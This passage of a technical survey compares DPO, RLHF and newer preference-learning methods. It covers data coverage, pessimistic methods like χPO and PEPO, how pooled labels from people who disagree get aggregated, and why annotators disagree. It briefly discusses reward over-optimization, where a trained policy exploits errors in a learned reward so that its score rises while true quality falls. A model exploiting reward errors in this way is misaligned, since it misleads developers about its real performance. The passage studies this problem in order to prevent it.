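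Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, base a proof on an example of this kind. They assume that the implicit rewards of A and B are each close to their true values, which is more than DPO's loss can guarantee, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. At a beta of 0.1, log-ratios of −1 put each implicit reward 0.1 below its true value of 0, so the bad policy meets even this condition if the tolerance is at least 0.1. In their version the reference model never writes C, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence is finite (about 8 nats in the example above). The proof shows that the conditions allow such a policy, but not that training would find it.

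### Coverage and concentrability

Coverage is how well the responses in a dataset represent those that a trained policy might produce. Theorists measure it with a concentrability coefficient, which compares a policy $\pi$ with the distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ that produced the recorded responses:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

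averaged over prompts. The coefficient is 1 for a policy that matches the data. In the example, it is 2 for a policy that always writes A and a million for one that always writes C.

Single-policy concentrability is $C^{\pi^*}$, the coefficient of one good policy $\pi^*$ that the developer wants to match. It is small if the data contain the responses that $\pi^*$ would write. All-policy concentrability is $\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C^{\pi}$, the largest coefficient in the class $\Pi$ of policies that training could produce. It is small only if the data also contain the responses that bad policies would write. In the example, if A is a good answer, single-policy concentrability is 2 and all-policy concentrability is a million.

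Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why plain DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose the learned reward has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on responses like those in the data. On the responses of another policy, the error can be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. With $J$ for a policy's average true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the trained policy, the shortfall is then, up to a constant,

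$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*} + C^{\hat\pi}}.$$

The first coefficient reflects underestimates of the good policy's quality, and the second reflects overestimates of the trained policy's quality. The overestimates are the dangerous errors, because training favors responses with high estimated rewards, including those whose rewards are overestimated. DPO does nothing to avoid poorly covered responses, so a guarantee has to account for the worst policy in the class. The result can be over-optimization, in which the training objective keeps improving while the true quality of responses falls.

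### What sampling from the policy changes

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means that the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ must stay below some constant for every policy and every response. This condition is closely related to all-policy concentrability. If it holds, DPO's shortfall is at most proportional to that constant times the typical reward error, but without global coverage DPO has no guarantee.

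RLHF needs less data coverage because its KL penalty, unlike the DPO loss, applies to whatever the current policy generates, including C. The argument also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which developers usually ensure by clipping or normalizing them. If no score exceeds $R'$ in absolute value, the RLHF policy stays within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference model, and the data need to cover only the policies within that distance.

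In the example with three responses, if the scores span one point and beta is 0.1, RLHF can raise the odds of C against the other responses by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That takes C from one in a million to at most about 2%, however wrong its score is. If the scores span two points with the same beta, the factor can reach about 485 million, and a badly wrong score can give C nearly all the probability.

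For real language models, the theorem indicates the direction of the difference more reliably than its size. At least one ten-token response has a reference probability below about $10^{-51}$, so the global coverage constant is enormous if the policy is unrestricted. But a policy within 20 nats of the reference model could still produce that response 17% of the time, which makes the constant in RLHF's guarantee almost as large, so RLHF partly shares the weakness. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence can permit enormous ratios, and they assume that the constant is reasonably small. They also conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF.

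Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) was designed to test the role of the KL penalty. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy, which need no new preference judgments. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 nats, compared with 69 for DPO. Its win rate was still lower than published results for PPO, which suggests that keeping the policy close to the reference model is only part of RLHF's advantage.

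The worst-case analysis also leaves out generalization. In a simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses using 16 shared features and trained with DPO on pairs drawn from only half of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but the training data provided no evidence about which of them were good.

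### Chi-squared preference optimization

A developer who cannot collect more data can make training more cautious about responses that the data barely cover, which theorists call pessimism. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide this caution because it grows with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the possible error in the reward depends on the ratio itself. For a response that has become a million times more likely than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the logarithm is only about 14.

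They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C^{\pi}-1)/2$ when the reference model wrote the data. The penalty thus grows directly with the coefficient that limits how far the developer can trust the learned reward. Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties changes one function in the loss. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) uses

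$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The loss for a pair is then $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)\big)$, with the size of the margin capped. At $\beta = 0.1$, a rare response that scores one point above all the others becomes about 22,000 times more likely under DPO's optimum but about 9 times more likely under $\chi$PO's.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses. The reference model generates a dataset of 100 pairs, producing a safe response 50% of the time, a worthless one 49% of the time, and two rare ones 0.5% of the time each. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner has no information in advance about which is which. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then pick the wrong one.

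With a wrong guess and a beta of 0.1, DPO produces the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and its average reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. $\chi$PO produces that response 3% of the time and averages 0.47. A larger beta raises DPO's average reward, but only to about 0.42 at best. RLHF with the same mistaken reward model and an unrestricted policy would produce the same policy as DPO, so the problem in this example comes from the KL penalty that both methods use.

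The general guarantee for $\chi$PO depends on single-policy concentrability. With a well-chosen beta, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $V$ limits the differences between implicit rewards. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 if $R$ is 1 but 22,000 if $R$ is 5. The guarantee also requires the reference model to have written the recorded responses. Many datasets fail that condition, including UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4.

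### PEPO, an ensemble trained on separate data

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this requirement by measuring uncertainty through disagreement. Their method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), has three steps:

1. Split the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts of equal size.
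2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly altered DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\text{margin} + \lambda)$. The positive number $\lambda$ reduces the margin needed to fit a label, and in theory it is larger where the data are thinner.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, and renormalize.

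If three policies give a response probabilities of 20%, 25% and 1%, the last step uses the lowest, 1% (leaving out the correction). For a response with 15%, 18% and 20%, it uses 15%. A response that gets a high probability from only some of the policies therefore loses to one that gets a moderate probability from all of them.

The renormalized probabilities over all responses are impossible to compute, but PEPO can sample from them. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest corrected probability divided by that policy's own. If it rejects the response, it draws another. This can take many attempts when the policies disagree, so Barla and colleagues used a token-by-token approximation in the large experiments. The policies share one frozen model and differ only in small sets of added weights, which keeps memory use modest.

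Their theorem limits the shortfall, measured by reward minus the KL penalty, to the smaller of two terms. The first, apart from logarithmic factors and powers of $R$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} e^{R}\, |\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{Y}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses. The other term shrinks faster as data accumulate, but it depends on a stricter version of single-policy concentrability. Neither contains the all-policy coefficient, and neither requires knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

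The proof is tabular, meaning that it treats every prompt and response as a separate item, so data on one gives no information about the others. This makes the guarantee empty for language models. With $10^{51}$ possible responses of ten tokens, $|\mathcal{Y}|^2$ is $10^{102}$. The theorem also requires $L = \lceil 3.5\log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{Y}|^2/\delta)\rceil$ policies, which is more than 800 even for a single prompt, whereas two or three worked best in the experiments. Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is extending the result to general policy classes.

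The experiments are still encouraging. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and leveled off. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and $\chi$PO won 70.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Barla and colleagues also trained the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B and call PEPO's performance there convincing. However, PEPO does not produce a single trained model, so it has to run several policies to generate each response, and developers cannot use the result as the starting point for another stage of training.

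### Why a reward model can help without adding information

The coverage argument explains how RLHF could avoid some of DPO's mistakes, but RLHF's advantage is still puzzling. Its reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and processing data cannot create new information (the data processing inequality). *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the advantage harder to explain by proving that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, optimization is exact, and the policy class contains DPO's unrestricted optimum. The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage.

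They then compared the methods on summarization with the Pythia family of models. They used the DPO loss for both the offline and online versions to rule out differences between optimizers. The offline version trained on the original pairs. For the online version, a reward model trained on those same pairs ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. Online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the dataset. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

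Several explanations did not fit well. Both versions used the same form of regularization, so straying from the reference model could not explain the whole gap. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the coverage proof, and they now treat coverage as a contributing factor. Tang and colleagues also tested coverage experimentally. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make optimization easier.

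Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a response can be simpler to learn than generating one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to recognize a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which a few examples may be enough to teach, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If training finds simple rules first, the reward model can learn a good rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds the complicated behavior that the rule implies. DPO has to learn that behavior directly from the pairs. The reward model narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, though it adds no information.

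Two findings support this account. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards, even though both started from the same model and used the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage where judging is no simpler than generating. They first tested this with two-word summaries, and the advantage shrank to about one point. They then rewarded word overlap with a human-written reference summary, so a perfect judge would need to know the reference text and could generate the best summary by copying it. Online training brought no improvement. Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length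 ones, so the preference pairs cover them better. In the second test, the reward model may have failed to learn the overlap score, which would make it of little use under any theory.

### When the reward model or the policy falls short

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that reward model and policy can express the same things. With unlimited data and exact optimization, the better method depends on which of the two is misspecified:

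| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model can express the true reward but the policy network cannot express the optimal policy, RLHF wins because it finds the best policy that the network can express, whereas DPO projects the true reward onto the network's implicit rewards, as in the example from Gopalan and colleagues. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, despite its fresh data and a carefully designed sampling scheme, does no better than offline DPO. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimizes a faulty reward that DPO does not need. When both models are limited, RLHF and DPO tie if the limitations are identical, and online DPO can then beat both.

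They tested these cases on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF performed better when only the policy was weak. DPO performed better when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. However, the DPO runs were online, so these tests provide little evidence about learning from fixed pairs.

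The second half of the analysis by Shi and colleagues concerns limited data and is closer to Swamy and colleagues' account. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability of each token has to reflect the value of everything that might follow it. That value depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities, so a simple reward can become a complicated target for the policy. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ pairs, the squared error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large, while a separate reward model can reach about $(k\log d)/n$.

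The reward model's advantage over DPO depends on how sparse the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that 4% to 8% of a reward model's features may be enough. With 1,000 features, 5% of them relevant, the formulas give the reward model about a threefold advantage, ignoring constants. Achieving this better rate requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical at scale. The proven upper bound on the practical substitute's error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is worse than DPO's rate in the range where the lower bound for DPO applies.

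The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem on this point because it used ordinary training. Shi and colleagues trained separate reward models and DPO policies from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models did better than the DPO policies at judging both which response was better and which was safer.

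## Mathematical analysis of pooling people who disagree

The same share of labels favoring a response can arise in different ways. If 60% of labels favor response A over response B, everyone may slightly prefer A and judge carelessly, or 60% of people may always want A while the other 40% always want B. The DPO loss is the same in both cases. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the best DPO policy writes A 98% of the time. This works well if everyone slightly prefers A, but if people are divided, 40% of them almost never get the response they want.

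*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO and RLHF both amplify majority preferences. It traces this to the KL penalty, in which a single constant controls both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how varied its responses are. The paper's remedy, Soft Preference Learning, uses a separate constant for each.

### Scores that follow the Borda count

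*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not in the reward model's input, such as who gave them. In its example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students.

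Suppose that 80% of the students come from high-income families, that three pieces of advice have the values below on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each student always picks the more valuable response.

| | Essay advice | Interview advice | Pell Grant advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to high-income students (80%) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Value to low-income students (20%) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
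| Average utility | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry score | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.97 |

The grant advice has the highest average utility and the lowest score. High-income students only mildly prefer the alternatives, but a mild preference produces the same label as a strong one.

The average share of comparisons won is a version of the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted scores always rank responses by their Borda count if the data compare all pairs equally often and the model can express any scores. The proof starts from the condition for maximum likelihood, which is that for every response $a$

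$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$ in one comparison against each rival, and the right side is its number of wins in the data. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of the wins. For the essay advice, the predicted number is σ(0.97) + σ(1.94) = 1.6, which equals the recorded 0.8 + 0.8.

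*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards follow the same order. If the reference model writes the three responses equally often, the students' average utility is 0.513. At a beta of 1, even with accurate labels, unlimited data and perfect training, DPO and RLHF both shift the policy to 66% essay advice and 9% grant advice, and average utility falls to 0.486.

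Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The example does not meet this condition because students disagree far more about the grant than about interviews.

Noise in people's choices can also help. Suppose a person who values two responses at $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose. At a $\kappa$ of 10, the essay advice beats the grant advice 58% of the time instead of 80%, and the fitted scores keep the same order. At a $\kappa$ of 1, people with mild preferences choose almost at random, the essay advice wins only 47% of the time, and the grant advice gets the highest score.

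No change to the loss can fix the problem in general. If the grant advice were worth only 0.20 to low-income students, every label in the original example would stay the same, but the advice's average utility would be 0.44, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice. Because the problem is in the labels, reward models trained on them have it too. Numerical ratings would avoid it if a rating of 7 meant the same thing to different people, because a least-squares fit to ratings converges to the average.

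Like the IPO optimum, the Borda count depends on which responses the developers compare. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the population values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. DPO ranks it on top when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first response on top when the third makes up 4%, even with unlimited data.

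To see how common this is, they estimated rewards for groups of respondents from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the comparisons were simulated and used survey answers rather than chatbot responses.

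### Majority cycles

Pooling can also create a preference cycle, which no set of scores can fit. Suppose Ana ranks three responses in the order A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

When each pair is compared equally often, DPO and RLHF leave the relative probabilities of the three responses unchanged. This is reasonable because the three rankings together favor no response over another. The result is harder to defend when the comparisons are unbalanced. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each other pair, A's score is 0.29 above C's. With a beta of 0.1 and a uniform reference model, DPO and RLHF then produce A about 19 times as often as C, although two of the three people prefer C. Experiments are needed to determine how often such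 cycles occur among real judges.

### A game between policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces scores with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. Two policies play a game in which each generates a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

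In the cycle, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. A policy that always produced A would lose to one that always produced C, but no policy has an advantage over the even mixture. The equilibrium does not depend on how often the data compare each pair, because the game uses only the share of people who prefer one response to another.

Practical versions also keep both players close to the reference model. One policy tries to raise, and the other to lower,

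$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty the game has exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) approaches the equilibrium by self-play. The current policy generates two outputs, a judge picks one, and a DPO-style loss updates the policy. The loss measures log-ratios against a blend of the reference model and the previous policy. The method beat earlier DPO-style methods, though the tests used image generators. It uses a logistic loss in place of the exact update, which would require each output's average win rate against the current policy, so guarantees for exact Nash learning do not automatically apply.

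Nash learning does not protect minority preferences. In the college example, the essay advice beats each alternative 80% of the time, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy never mentions the Pell Grant.

### How much average utility pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by dividing a population's best achievable average utility by its average utility under the trained policy. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. In the college example, the ratio is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25 if the policy always gives the essay advice.

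They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with the same $\kappa$ for everyone. (They call $\kappa$ beta, but it is unrelated to the beta in DPO.) They consider one prompt at a time, with an unrestricted policy and, for the bounds below, unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions DPO and RLHF are equivalent. For large $\kappa$, the distortions are roughly as follows:

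| | No limit on KL divergence | Policy must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and RLHF | Between $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$ | Grows at least exponentially with $\kappa$ |
| Nash learning | $\kappa/2$ | $\kappa/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | $\kappa/2$ | $\kappa/2$ |

The exact bound for Nash learning is $\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$. If people choose their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so Nash learning achieves about 43% of the available average utility in the worst case. The bound for DPO and RLHF without a KL limit is the square of this, or about 5.5.

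Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce identical data. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4.6, and 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The larger group's mild preferences balance the smaller group's strong ones, so every comparison splits evenly. The special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from one comparison per person.

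DPO and RLHF can do much worse when the responses in the data differ from those the policy can write. In a case modeled on the proof by Gölz and colleagues, again with a $\kappa$ of 4.6, 96% of people value response A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, and the other 4% value B at 1 and everything else at 0. Of the responses in the data, 99% are C or near-copies of it, perhaps because a stronger model wrote them, but the reference model almost never writes C.

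B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a slightly higher score than A. People prefer A to B in 70% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to affect the scores much. If the KL limit prevents the policy from moving to C but lets it choose freely between A and B, it moves to B. Its average utility is then 0.04, about a fifth of A's 0.21. A similar example with $\kappa = 10$ gives a ratio of 500 instead of about 5. Nash learning avoids this mistake because the rival policy is under the same KL limit, so the outcome depends on how A does against B.

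The example needs pairs from a source very unlike the policy, so it supports the criticism of fixed data as well as the criticism of the objective. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the reference model writes the pairs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports that Oko and colleagues later proved that RLHF's distortion in that case grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, as Nash learning's does. Their proof requires developers to clip the fitted rewards before training the policy, a step that ordinary DPO lacks. All of these are worst-case results, and they do not show how much utility is lost with a typical dataset.

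### What more information about annotators can recover

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer would need to know to maximize average utility with a DPO-like loss. They divide people into types with different rewards and write $\Delta_u$ for the reward difference between two responses according to type $u$. DPO in effect treats the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ as if it were $\sigma$ of the average difference $\bar\Delta$. A better approximation is

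$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

Calculating the extra term requires the variance between people, which standard estimators cannot recover from anonymous labels. Knowing which two labels came from the same person is enough. Suppose half of the population picks A 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent. But a person who judges the pair twice picks A both times in 41% of cases, compared with 25% under indifference. In a simulation with three types of people, DPO favored a compromise response, while the corrected loss favored the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is an approximation, so it doesn't guarantee the best policy.

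An exact solution requires a label from every type on every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree, because for $k$ equally common types

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{k\bar\Delta}.$$

If two types of people have reward differences of 3 and −1, the average is 1. The log-odds of the pooled labels are only 0.45, but the log-odds among unanimous labels are 2, the number of types $k$ times the average. The repaired loss is therefore the DPO loss with the margin multiplied by $k$, computed only on pairs with unanimous labels.

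Discarding the pairs on which types disagree can waste nearly all the data. If ten types are each indifferent between two responses, their labels all agree only 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this general kind must discard the disagreements to find the best policy. This limitation comes from DPO and other direct methods, since a developer who knows the types can instead fit a separate reward model to each, average the scores and use every label. The averaged scores can also relabel the pairs for ordinary DPO, though this requires training and storing the extra models.

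They tested the unanimous-label loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They resampled the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test didn't show the method's main drawback. Separate reward models were more accurate, with 89.6% agreement when trained on pooled labels and 93.9% on unanimous ones. So in this test, disagreement between types accounted for much less of DPO's error than whatever makes DPO less accurate than a reward model.

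Reward models can also record disagreement when nobody knows who gave which label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to output a range of possible scores for each response, using data in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. DPO's implicit reward is a single number for each response, so it cannot represent such a range. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests asking people for more than a choice between two responses, since the outcome depends on what people are asked as well as on how their votes are counted.

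### Whether some rule is unavoidable

A defender of DPO can reply that any policy serving people who disagree has to settle their disagreements somehow. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) supports this by proving that alignment is a form of voting problem when people's utilities are linear functions of a response's features. On this view, DPO already uses a respectable voting rule, the Borda count, and replacing DPO only replaces that rule with another.

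Strong arguments support using average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites economist John Harsanyi's theorem that society must maximize the sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: individuals and society both follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever all individuals are. Shirali and colleagues add that choices reveal each person's utilities only up to an added constant. Changing that constant for one person can change which response is best for the worst-off person, but not which response has the highest average utility.

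But average utility gives extra weight to intense preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The models in this section also estimate intensity from how consistently people choose, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much. The Borda count is also flawed, because people can gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by voting against a close rival of their favorite.

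Some rule for combining conflicting preferences is necessary, but that does not justify the one DPO applies by default. Few developers would deliberately choose a rule under which the winner between two responses can depend on how often a third appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question. A developer who fits DPO or an ordinary reward model to pooled labels makes that choice implicitly.

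The reply also assumes that everyone must get the same policy. In the college example, a chatbot that knew which students came from low-income families could give them the grant advice and everyone else the essay advice. Average utility would be 0.68, higher than any single policy for all students could achieve.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this idea by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Compared with serving the coffees at random, Nash learning for the whole population raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-served group, the best single policy gave 1.28 times the average utility that Nash learning did. A policy that used age, coffee expertise and other characteristics reduced the ratio to 1.08.

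## Studies of how people compare responses

Two people who compare the same responses often pick different winners. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference* (2023), where up to 10 annotators compared the outputs of pairs of language models, annotators agreed about 70% of the time. *ELSPR* (2025) cites a study in which annotators agreed 65.7% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 70% agreement would mean that 82% of people preferred the same response, and a dataset with one label per pair would record the minority's choice 18% of the time.

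### Why annotators disagree

In the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement comes from random error around scores that everyone shares. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined this explanation with two datasets of human judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked a tie, a slight preference or a clear preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even though Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

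These rates alone don't rule out random error. Four people with identical tastes, each with an 80% chance of picking the better response, would split on 59% of pairs.

Three members of the team read samples of the divided pairs and assigned one or more causes of disagreement to each. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and vague prompts were also common causes, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Carelessness about two nearly equal responses would rarely produce that pattern. Separating taste from error properly would still require asking the same person about the same pair twice, but these datasets collected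 judgments from different people.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model trained on each MultiPref pair's majority label gave its favored response an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed, and 66% when most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. Both versions favored one response about as strongly on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed. The likelihood for an evenly divided pair is highest when both responses get equal rewards, but a model that has to predict the split from the text can fail to detect that a pair is divisive, even when the disagreement is present in the individual labels.

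### Ties and forced choices

The DPO loss cannot record a judgment that two responses are equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers avoid the problem. Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses, and the developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses and paired the ones that a reward model ranked highest and lowest.

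Whether discarding ties distorts the remaining data depends on how people decide that two responses are tied. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, judges call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. If the threshold makes equally good responses tie half the time, a response that is one point better wins 47.5% of comparisons, ties 41.5% and loses 11%. It wins 81% of the comparisons that aren't ties, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a lead of about 1.5 points instead of one. In Davidson's 1970 model, ties leave the ratio of wins to losses unchanged, so discarding them wastes data but doesn't exaggerate the difference.

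Chen and colleagues adapted the DPO loss to both models and tested the adapted losses on translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence. The two versions furthest apart on an automatic quality score formed a clear pair, and the two closest formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring version as the winner, made translations worse at nearly every KL divergence from the reference model. The adapted losses, which treated these pairs as ties, matched the quality of DPO on clear pairs alone at a smaller KL divergence.

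A model trained with DPO on only the clear pairs predicted a near-certain win for one response in most tied pairs, even though the two responses were almost equally good. These experiments show how ties affect training, but not how often people would judge two responses to be tied, because automatic scores, not human judges, selected the tied pairs.

### Cycles in people's choices

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who usually choose A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) calls this strong stochastic transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that they choose A over C at least half the time.

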